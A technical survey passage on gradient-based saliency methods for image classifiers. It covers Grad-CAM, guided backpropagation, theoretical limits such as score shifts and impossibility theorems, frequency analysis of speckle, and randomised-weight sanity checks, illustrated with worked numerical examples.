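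Guided backpropagation maps look clean because they show so few pixels. In the variant that *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses, a pixel appears only if some path leads from it to the output through active units, with a positive derivative at every step. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that the "cat" and "dog" maps for a photograph of both animals were almost identical. *SmoothGrad* reports that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods it compared, but was the worst at separating two objects and often failed on plain backgrounds. The method also fails the randomisation check, which tests whether the map changes when random weights replace the learned ones. A close match between such a map and a person's outline of the dog is therefore poor evidence that the network used the dog to decide.

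### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM gives up fine detail to get maps that differ between classes. It stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer and averages the derivatives over each feature map $A^k$, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of positions in a feature map. Take two feature maps of two by two values with weights of 0.5 and −1:

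$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU removes the bottom row, where the second feature counts against the class, and only the top-left corner remains. Selvaraju and colleagues expected such regions to belong to other objects. When they left out the ReLU, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

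The averaging discards the positions of the derivatives. The weight of 0.5 for the first feature could come from a derivative of 2 in the bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere. The map would still highlight the top left, where the feature is active, although a small change to the feature there would not affect the score.

The resolution of a Grad-CAM map depends on the layer it is computed from. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions, so each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and software interpolates between the blocks. In one test, the map missed the thin frames of bicycles, which Selvaraju and colleagues attribute to this coarseness. Earlier layers have finer grids of 28 by 28 or 56 by 56, but their maps localised objects steadily worse because those layers respond to local patterns rather than objects. To recover detail,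 Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows fine lines within the region for the class, but these lines come from guided backpropagation, which hardly distinguishes one class from another.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. On ImageNet with VGG-16, bounding boxes from its maps had a localization error of 56.51% for the top predicted class, compared with 61.12% for boxes from gradient maps with colour segmentation. Its maps are smooth blobs that resemble human maps averaged over many people. Part of any advantage over a plain gradient map may come from this smoothness alone, so a fair comparison would first blur the gradient map to the same scale.

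Size matters too. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, describe three feature maps with 80 positions each, which respond to parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 positions. If the derivative is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region appears 7.5 times fainter than the largest. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives:

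$$w_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

$Y_c$ is the exponential of the class score. The coefficients $\alpha^k_{ij}$ come from higher derivatives, which the software can compute from the first derivatives, so a single backward pass is still enough. In the simple example, Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose coefficients that make all three regions equally bright. Equal brightness could affect agreement with human maps on a picture of several dogs, where people may mark every dog and Grad-CAM may show mainly the largest.

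### Meaning, resolution and cost

In the table, one pass means a forward run through the network followed by a backward run.

| Method | What the number means | Resolution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Effect of a small change in the pixel on the score | Single pixels | 1 pass |
| Gradient times input | The pixel's contribution under the local linear approximation, measured from zero | Single pixels | 1 pass |
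| Integrated gradients | The pixel's share of the difference in output between image and baseline | Single pixels | 20–300 passes per baseline |
| FullGrad | Sum of rescaled pixel and bias contributions, without signs | Single pixels mixed with coarser layers | 1 pass, keeping gradients from all layers |
| SmoothGrad | Average effect of a small change over noisy copies of the image | Single pixels | About 50 passes |
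| Guided backpropagation | Strength of the signal left after blocking negative signals at each ReLU; not a derivative | Single pixels | 1 pass |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the features active at that position, if positive | Grid of the chosen layer, such as 14 by 14 | 1 forward and part of a backward run |
| Grad-CAM++ | As for Grad-CAM, with weights that depend less on the size of the region | Grid of the chosen layer | 1 forward and part of a backward run |

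## Theory: what a gradient can and cannot say about a decision

In general, no single map captures both sensitivity and contribution, though one that did would settle many disagreements between attribution methods. Other results concern the scores themselves, how an image is encoded, and what anyone can infer about a network from a map, but several of these results do not apply to the plain gradient.

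### Sensitivity and contribution in one map

The proof in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* depends on how the paper defines sensitivity and contribution. A sensitivity map should have weak dependence, meaning that it stays the same throughout any region of images in which the network is linear. A contribution map should be complete, meaning that it accounts for the whole output. For completeness, the paper requires only that the output can be computed from the map and the image, whereas the usual rule requires the map's values to add up to the output.

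For an image with one pixel, the score inside a region is a straight line, $wx + b$. Under weak dependence, the map is a single number that can depend on $w$ and $b$ but not on $x$. Completeness requires that number to determine the line's value at every $x$ in the region. But a line has a slope and an intercept, and one number cannot determine both. The lines $3x + 1$ and $3x - 1$ both have a gradient of 3, but their values at $x = 2$ are 7 and 5. An image with $D$ pixels has the same problem, because its map has $D$ numbers and the linear function has $D + 1$ coefficients.

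This counting argument holds only if the map changes continuously with the weights. An artificial rule could otherwise pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, but no practical attribution method does that. The exceptions that matter are networks without bias terms, where the constants are all zero, and images that lie in the same linear region as their baseline, but neither is common. Most modern networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales features by their running averages. In the paper's experiments, the constants from this step were often much larger than the ordinary biases.

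A plain gradient map does not reflect constants added to a class score. Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 2 and "wolf" a score of 4. Adding 5 to the final-layer bias for "dog" changes the prediction from wolf to dog, but the gradient map of the "dog" score does not change. Two networks can therefore label the same image differently and still have identical gradient maps for each class.

One number per pixel is also not enough when pixels matter as a group. A bicycle is still recognisable if any one pixel is missing, but not if a whole wheel is. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends completeness to groups with a property called Sensitivity-n, which requires the values of any $n$ pixels to add up to the drop in score when those pixels are removed. Suppose the score is 1 if either of two pixels is bright and 0 otherwise,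 and both are bright. Each pixel must have a value of 0, because removing it alone doesn't change the score. But removing both lowers the score by 1, so their values must also add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0.

### Adding the same function to every class score

The constants allow different decisions to share a map. The reverse can happen too: Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that networks with identical probabilities for every image can have completely different gradient maps. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to every class score, so that $\tilde z_i(x) = z_i(x) + g(x)$. Then

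$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{z_i}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i, \qquad \nabla \tilde z_i = \nabla z_i + \nabla g$$

The factor $e^g$ cancels from the probabilities, but the gradient of every score changes by $\nabla g$.

Suppose the scores for "dog", "wolf" and "cat" are 2, 1 and 0, and the top-left pixel has a brightness of 0.5. If $g$ is ten times the pixel's brightness, adding it to each score gives 7, 6 and 5. The probabilities remain 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 however bright the pixel gets. But adding $g$ raises the derivative of each score with respect to that pixel by 10, so the map will probably peak there. The network that Birchfield trained on white squares had a similar peak, but its decision did depend on the corner.

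The same trick can make a gradient map agree with a human importance map. For one image, let $h_i$ be the value of pixel $i$ in the human map and let $g(x) = \lambda \sum_i h_i x_i$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, any two pixels with different values in the human map have the same order in the gradient map, and the network's classifications don't change.

The change does not affect the gradient of the probability, because the probability is the same function of the image before and after. The formula from Lerma and Lucas contains only differences between the derivatives of two scores, and $\nabla g$ cancels in each difference. The change also does not affect the gradient of the usual training loss or the gradient of the difference between two class scores, such as "dog" minus "wolf".

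SmoothGrad and integrated gradients have the same problem if they start from the score, because they average derivatives that already include $\nabla g$. Choosing a different output, such as the probability, helps. But the probability map depends on all the classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score.

Srinivas and Fleuret add that probability and loss gradients can also be manipulated. Adding a ripple $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\varepsilon$ but can change each derivative by up to $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and a derivative by up to 10. This objection is weaker than the shift because the ripple alters the network's response to tiny changes in the input, and the gradient correctly reflects that, whereas the shift has no effect on any probability. A more practical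 concern is that the loss and its gradient are both close to zero when the network is very confident, so small random effects of training can dominate the map.

### Why ordinary gradient maps still look orderly

Training does not directly prevent such a function $g$, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. The score gradients of a trained network could therefore be arbitrary in principle, but they tend to have a recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation, which is that the exponential of a class score can serve as an unnormalised probability density, a measure of how typical an image is of its class. The gradient of the dog score then points towards images that are more typical of dogs. If this implicit density resembles the real distribution of dog photographs, the gradient should have a sensible structure.

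They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with four versions of an 18-layer network. The first was trained in the standard way. The second had an extra training term, called score matching, that moves the implicit density closer to the real distribution, the third had a term that moves it further away, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. For each version, they generated images by repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a class score, then counted how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

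| Training | Accuracy on real test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They also replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's mean colour and measured how well each network still classified. Classification suffered least with the maps from score matching and the gradient penalty, and most with those from anti-score matching. When they tested all four sets of maps on the standard network, the score-matching and gradient-penalty maps again did better than the standard network's own.

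This last result matters for comparisons with people. If another network's gradients identify unimportant pixels better than the network's own, a gradient map may partly reflect general knowledge of where objects are in photographs. People have that knowledge too, so the network's map could match theirs without showing which features the network uses to tell a dog from a wolf.

The explanation is still a hypothesis. The gradient penalty does not refer to the distribution of images, yet it gave the most recognisable maps, so smoother scores may be enough to produce orderly ones. Srinivas and Fleuret don't know why ordinary training should give a realistic density. They nevertheless advise against using score gradients to interpret a classifier, except in networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

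### A constant added to every image

The score shift changes the network's output. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input instead and left the output alone. They added the same constant image $m$ to every picture and adjusted the biases in the first layer to cancel it:

$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Everything after the first weighted sum is the same for both networks. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable attribution method should therefore give the same map for both, a requirement they called input invariance.

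"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compares two versions of a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both reach 98.3% accuracy. In a single unit with a weight of 3 and a bias of −1, a pixel of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5. After the shift, the pixel is −0.5 and the bias is 2, so the output is still 0.5. The gradient is 3 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1.5 to −1.5.

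| Method | Every pixel lowered by 1 | Checkerboard or drawn cat added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient times input | Changes | Changes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the darkest pixel value | Same map | Changes |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

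Guided backpropagation and PatternNet, a method that estimates which input patterns activate the network's units, also gave the same maps for both encodings. PatternAttribution, a related method, takes its reference point from how the pixels vary together across the data, which compensates for a constant shift in the input. SmoothGrad is as stable as the method whose maps it averages.

Kindermans and colleagues computed the constant that would make gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat, and limited it to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the maps as the explanation for a digit.

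This construction is less natural in a convolutional network. Each filter has one bias for all positions, so the biases can absorb a uniform change in brightness, apart from effects at the padded borders. They cannot absorb an added picture of a cat, because it changes different positions by different amounts. The network would need an extra step that subtracts the picture from every input.

Integrated gradients also have a good defence. These maps explain the difference between an image and a baseline, so shifting one without the other changes the comparison. If both shift by the same constant, $x - x'$ stays the same and so does the map. On this view, the test shows that a baseline of zeros has no meaning until someone specifies what zero stands for, not that the method is broken. Kindermans and colleagues accept that the right baseline or normalisation of the data can prevent these failures,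 but they see no general rule for choosing one.

The plain gradient passes this test because the derivative of a constant is zero, which doesn't show that it is reliable in other ways. Another harmless transformation, rescaling a color channel, reverses the result. If we double the red values of every image and halve the first-layer weights for red, the network's output doesn't change. The derivatives for red are halved, which can change the ranking of pixels in the gradient map, but gradient times input stays the same.

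### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a large group of methods, an attribution map can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a network behaves. This includes simple questions, such as whether brightening a certain pixel slightly would raise the score.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the values in its map sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and a reference output, which may be the output for one baseline or an average over several. It is linear if the map for the sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of including a feature over many combinations of the others. The class of possible models must be rich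 enough that a model's behaviour near the image does not determine its behaviour further away, a condition neural networks easily meet. The baseline must lie outside this neighbourhood of the image, because otherwise the difference in output would itself provide information about the model's behaviour there.

The reason is visible with one pixel, a baseline of 0 and an image value of 2. Compare two small ReLU networks:

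$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad B(x) = 2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

$A$ and $B$ both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so any complete method gives the pixel a value of 1 in both. But brightening the pixel raises $A$ and lowers $B$. (In the earlier saturation example the value is also 1, and brightening has no effect.) A rule that uses only this value must treat $A$ and $B$ alike. If it predicts with probability $q$ that the score rises, it is right about $A$ with probability $q$ and about $B$ with probability $1 - q$. Its average accuracy over the two is therefore 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

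The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient. The gradient is linear, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, but its values do not add up to a difference in output. It also distinguishes the two networks, since the derivative is 1 for $A$ and −1 for $B$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that using the gradient gives the right answer to such questions whenever the change is small enough.

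The theorem rules out particular inferences from complete and linear attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It shows that the values of integrated gradients cannot guarantee a correct answer about the model's behaviour near the image if we know only that the model belongs to a rich class, but it does not show that they always mislead.

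### Narrower questions and trained networks

Defenders of gradient maps can accept all of this and still correctly claim that the derivative of the score describes how that score responds to small changes. For questions about the decision rather than one score, they can use the derivative of the probability, which avoids the ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret found. How small the changes must be depends on the network. In $B$, the gradient at the image describes the score's response only until the pixel falls to 1.

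To find the effect of a specific change, a researcher can also run the network on the altered image instead of using a map. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can work better than a more complicated attribution method. The gradient has the advantage of covering every pixel in one backward pass, but it describes only the effect of small changes.

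Another reply is that trained networks need not resemble networks built to defeat a method. Nobody would expect ordinary training to add a multiple of a human importance map to every class score. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that training may add helpful structure, but when they tested trained networks on images, all the methods, including the gradient, performed close to random guessing. The gradient is accurate for small enough changes, so the tests presumably involved larger ones. These results make this reply much weaker for practical questions, though other tasks and networks could give different results.

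*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps only linearity from the axioms. It argues that completeness and the requirement to give a non-zero value to any input that changes the output are too restrictive. It starts from indicator functions, which are 1 inside a region and 0 outside it. The right attribution should be easier to agree on for such simple functions, and sums of them can approximate any continuous model on a bounded range of inputs. A method built this way need not be complete, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not automatically apply to it, but its maps may still be uninformative.

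A gradient map can correctly show a network's sensitivity and still differ from what a person would mark. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, inputs that have no statistical association with the class but help a model cancel noise in other inputs. Suppose the brightness of a dog's fur depends on both the dog and the lighting, while the brightness of the wall behind it depends only on the lighting. A classifier can remove the effect of the lighting by subtracting the wall's brightness from the fur's. Its gradient is then 1 for the fur and −1 for the wall, so both have the same absolute importance, although the wall alone gives no information about whether there is a dog. A person asked to mark the evidence for a dog would mark only the fur. The two maps can disagree without either being wrong, because one shows the network's sensitivity and the other shows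 the evidence for a dog.

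## Frequency analysis: why gradient maps are noisy

A plain gradient map usually looks like a scatter of bright dots around the object, whereas the maps people make consist of connected patches. Researchers have used Fourier analysis to measure this difference and trace it through the layers of a network, but they disagree about whether the dots are an artefact to remove or a correct record of how the network responds.

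### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how often brightness rises and falls across an image. It is low in a sky that darkens slowly towards the top and high in a wire mesh. The Fourier transform writes an image, or an importance map, as a sum of waves. For one row of $N$ values $m_0, \dots, m_{N-1}$,

$$F(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} m_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad P(k) = |F(k)|^2$$

where $P(k)$ is the power of the wave that completes $k$ cycles across the row. Two rows with the same values in a different order can have very different spectra:

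$$(4,4,0,0) = (2,2,2,2) + (2,2,-2,-2)$$
$$(4,0,4,0) = (2,2,2,2) + (2,-2,2,-2)$$

The wave in the first row completes one cycle, and the wave in the second completes two, the most that four pixels can hold. A low-pass filter removes all waves above a chosen cut-off frequency. With a cut-off of one cycle, the filter leaves the first row unchanged and turns the second into (2, 2, 2, 2). Speckle in a gradient map is power at high spatial frequencies.

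### Speckle from pooling and strides

In *Gradient strikes back*, Muzellec, Andéol and colleagues (2023) averaged the frequency spectra of maps from many attribution methods over 1,000 images, using the convolutional network ResNet50. Maps from gradient methods had power at almost all frequencies. Methods that alter the image and record the change in output, such as RISE, which hides random regions, gave maps with nearly all their power at low frequencies. Such maps are smooth partly because a method that hides coarse regions cannot produce fine detail, whatever the network does.

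Following the gradient backwards from the class score showed where the speckle came from. In ResNet50, high-frequency power jumped at the start of each block of layers, where the backward pass crosses a step that had shrunk the feature maps, and stayed roughly level within the block. In VGG16, the convolutions smoothed the gradient a little, but high-frequency power jumped at every max-pooling layer.

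The jumps follow from the backward rule for max pooling, which passes the whole signal to one position in each window. Suppose two windows of two pixels each receive a signal of 4, and the left pixel was the larger in both. Max pooling passes back (4, 0, 4, 0), while average pooling divides the signal evenly and passes back (2, 2, 2, 2). Strided convolutions, which move the filter several positions at a time, can have a similar effect. If a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, every second pixel lies under two filter positions and the rest under only one. Even a uniform signal can then come back as stripes, or as a checkerboard in two dimensions. Muzellec and colleagues found checkerboards in the gradients after max pooling even when they averaged over 128 images.

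They then replaced max pooling with average pooling, and high-frequency power fell in both networks. In VGG16, average pooling left less high-frequency power than the convolutions did. In ResNet50, they also replaced the strided convolutions, so that result does not isolate the effect of max pooling. A separate test on VGG16 suggests that stride also contributes. Max pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than with a stride of 2, though a stride of 4 added no more than a stride of 2.

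An untrained ResNet50 with random weights had almost the same profile as the trained one, and an untrained VGG16 had slightly more high-frequency power than its trained version. Most of the speckle in these two networks therefore comes from the architecture rather than from training. The vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and has no max pooling, had smoother gradients, and training seemed to add some high frequencies.

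### FORGrad and its gains

FORGrad, the remedy from Muzellec and colleagues, applies a low-pass filter to the gradient before the attribution method uses it. For each network and method, they tried many cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the highest faithfulness score, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The insertion score tracks the class probability as pixels are added in order of importance, and the deletion score tracks it as they are removed in that order. A cut-off of 224 leaves the gradient unchanged. The best cut-off for gradient times input on a ResNet50 was 10, and at 5 the map became too diffuse to read.

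They measured the gains on another 1,280 photographs. The networks were ViT, ResNet50V2 (a variant of ResNet50) and ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network). VarGrad and SquareGrad are variants of SmoothGrad that take the variance and the mean square, respectively, of the gradients over noisy copies of an image.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
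| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.34 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

On ResNet50V2, filtering brought SmoothGrad close to RISE, which had the best score at 0.41. Computing 100 filtered plain gradient maps took less than a second, compared with 626 seconds for 100 RISE maps. Gains on ViT were mostly small, as one would expect from its smoother gradients. Integrated gradients got worse on ConvNeXt, so a cut-off chosen on one set of images does not always help on another.

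In a control on ResNet50 that filled removed areas with random noise, the plain gradient's insertion score improved from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. Perhaps the network needs connected regions to recognise an object, while altering scattered pixels is enough to disrupt recognition.

Another measure, μFidelity, hardly changed on ResNet50V2. It correlates the importance of random groups of pixels with the drop in score when those pixels are replaced. Muzellec and colleagues argue that it favours speckle, because random maps of scattered dots scored 0.31 on it and random maps of blobs only 0.14. Both scored near zero on the faithfulness score. That is a fair defence of the faithfulness score, but the cut-off was tuned to it, so gains on it are weaker evidence than gains on an independent measure would be.

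Filtering the finished map instead of the gradient also helped. For the plain gradient on ResNet50, both methods gave 0.28. For SmoothGrad, filtering the map gave 0.32, while filtering the gradient gave 0.37.

### Differentiation and averaging as filters

Besides pooling, differentiation itself causes speckle because it exaggerates rapid changes. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) proves that the gradient amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over any distribution of perturbed images suppresses them. Here, "frequency" means how rapidly the network's output oscillates as the value of one pixel changes, not how rapidly a map changes from one pixel to the next.

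A single wave is enough to see both effects. If the score contains a term $a\sin(\omega x)$, where $x$ is the pixel's value, its derivative is $a\omega\cos(\omega x)$. As with the ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret added to the loss, a tiny but rapid wave can dominate the gradient. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixel and averaging multiplies the wave by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. SmoothGrad does both, and the combined factor is

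$$\omega\, e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

This is small for very slow waves and for very rapid ones, and largest at ω = 1/σ. SmoothGrad therefore passes a band of frequencies whose position depends on the noise level:

| Frequency ω | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.07 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

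Suppose the score depends on one pixel through a wave of frequency 2 and on another through a wave of the same size but frequency 10. At σ = 0.1 the second pixel can look about three times as important as the first, and at σ = 0.5 it disappears. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur when SmoothGrad averages squared gradients, for which their factor is $\|\omega\|^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}$, with frequency in cycles. They warn against adjusting the noise until the map looks as expected. They suggest instead choosing the noise level whose band best matches the network's own spectrum, or averaging the maps over many levels.

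### Smoothness against faithfulness

A second theorem, from *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), connects rapid changes in the score to speckle across the picture. For images in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, a function with more power at very high frequencies has a gradient map with more power at very high spatial frequencies. Roughly, if the slope of the score changes sharply with brightness, two neighbouring pixels that differ only slightly in brightness can have very different derivatives. The proof needs experimental support because it treats the network as a kernel method, an idealisation that suits very wide networks, and approximates the image by a straight line near one sharp change.

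That support comes from networks trained with a smoothed version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta u}\right)$$

A small β rounds off the corner of ReLU at zero, and a very large β restores it. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gradient maps became more speckled on average as β rose. The networks stopped training at a fixed accuracy to make the comparison fair. When they trained past this limit, the networks with a smaller β were less accurate. Batch normalisation also increased the speckle considerably, while skip connections, which carry features past a layer unchanged, had a slight effect.

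Mehrpanah and colleagues measure speckle by the expected frequency, the power-weighted average of a map's spatial frequencies. They measure unfaithfulness by the explanation gap, the difference between a method's expected frequency and the plain gradient's. The table gives expected frequencies in the paper's units. The first two networks are small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, and the others were trained on ImageNet.

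| Method | ReLU network | SoftPlus network, β = 0.9 | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 | 0.253 | 0.221 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.177 | 0.133 | 0.181 |

On ResNet50, Grad-CAM gives the smoothest map and has the largest gap, 0.130. With SoftPlus, the plain gradient is already smoother and has no gap, so the paper argues that controlling a network's high frequencies can make maps smoother without making them less faithful.

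However, the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the measure cannot test whether it is a good explanation. A small gap also does not mean that two maps are alike. Integrated gradients are within 0.001 of the plain gradient on ViT-B/16, although they measure contribution rather than sensitivity. FORGrad would have a nonzero gap on this measure while improving the insertion score. These results would not conflict, because "faithful" has a different meaning in each paper.

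### Artefact or true record

Muzellec and colleagues regard most of the high-frequency content as noise. Apart from the untrained networks, their main evidence is a prediction test. They made small random changes to 1,000 images and predicted the new output from gradients filtered at various cut-offs. Even strong filtering hardly increased the error. On ConvNeXt and ViT, a gradient of zeros or of shuffled values gave errors about ten times as large as those from the most heavily filtered gradient.

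Random changes are a lenient test, though. If the gradient is (4, 0, 4, 0) and the pixels change by (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01), the full gradient predicts that the score will rise by 0.08, while the filtered gradient, (2, 2, 2, 2), predicts no change. The full gradient is right for small enough changes, so the filter has removed correct information about how the network responds to fine detail. Muzellec and colleagues also prove that filtering recovers the "true" gradient, but their proof assumes the disputed point, that the computed gradient is a true one plus noise.

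The speckle may instead be a property of the function the network computes. The SoftPlus experiments support this, since changing the function changed the speckle. The loss of accuracy also suggests that sharp changes in the function are somewhat useful to the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite earlier work for the stronger claim that ReLU networks sometimes rely on single pixels, but they do not test it.

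Much of the evidence fits both readings. Max pooling is part of the network, so the checkerboard it produces in the gradient map correctly describes how the network responds to tiny changes in the input. But an untrained network produces the same pattern, so it is little evidence of what the trained network learned to recognise. Someone studying how small changes to pixels can mislead a classifier should keep the speckle. Filtering it out is reasonable when studying which parts of a photograph identify a dog, provided the cut-off is reported.

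### Speckle and human maps

Human importance maps are smooth because people mark or uncover areas many pixels wide, and averaging across people smooths the maps further. Speckle in a network's gradient map can lower its agreement with human maps even when the important pixels lie in the same region. The amount of speckle depends on pooling, strides, activation functions and normalisation, so a ranking of networks by how closely their plain gradient maps match human maps may partly reflect these design choices. For example, replacing max pooling with average pooling could raise a network's rank without making it use more of the features that people use.

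Muzellec and colleagues did not compare their maps with human ones, before or after filtering, so FORGrad does not show how much of the disagreement is due to speckle. Their cut-offs also differ between networks, so the filtered maps still differ in smoothness. A comparison with human maps would need to bring all the maps to the same smoothness or report agreement at several cut-offs for every network.

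## Experiments with randomised weights and planted evidence

The gradient map of an untrained ResNet50 has nearly the same speckle as that of a trained one, so at least part of a gradient map does not depend on learning. Researchers can measure that part by randomising a trained network's weights and computing the map again. They can also plant a cue that the network has to use, so that they know beforehand what a correct map would show.

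### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomisation check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their main network was Inception v3, whose top five predictions include the right class for 93.9% of ImageNet test photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the class scores back to the layers next to the image, and recomputed the maps after every step. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact. They also ran the check on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

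Their other test trained a network on shuffled labels instead of randomising its weights. The network memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains how images relate to labels should look very different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
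|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline of the object persists, signs change | Shape of the digit persists, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Most of the digit still has positive values |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed. In the most striking case, the guided backpropagation map of a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same architecture with random weights.

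The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs. With absolute values, the rank correlation with the original map stayed high through many steps. With signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A small invented example with pixel values of (0, 8, 1, 0) shows how this can happen:

| | Gradient | Gradient times input |
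|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, −1, 3, 1) | (0, −8, 3, 0) |
| Random | (−1, 2, 1, −3) | (0, 16, 1, 0) |

Although every derivative has changed, the absolute products rank the pixels identically, giving a correlation of 1, because the bright second pixel dominates both maps. The signed products have a correlation of −0.33. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying an image by random vectors and finding that the image's structure still dominated the result.

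### Why an edge map looks like an explanation

Random weights do not turn an image into noise. Take a row of eight pixels with one edge, (1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5), and a network that applies a single random filter, (2, −1), then ReLU, and adds up the results. The filter gives 1, 1, 1, −3, 5, 5 and 5, so ReLU blocks only the position that straddles the edge. Leaving out the two border pixels, the gradient is

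$$(1,\; 1,\; -1,\; 2,\; 1,\; 1)$$

The dark and bright areas get the same value and only the two pixels at the edge differ, even though nothing in this example has been learned. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same result for a three-by-three filter, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active, and that pattern changes at edges. They suspect something similar happens when layers are stacked, but don't prove it.

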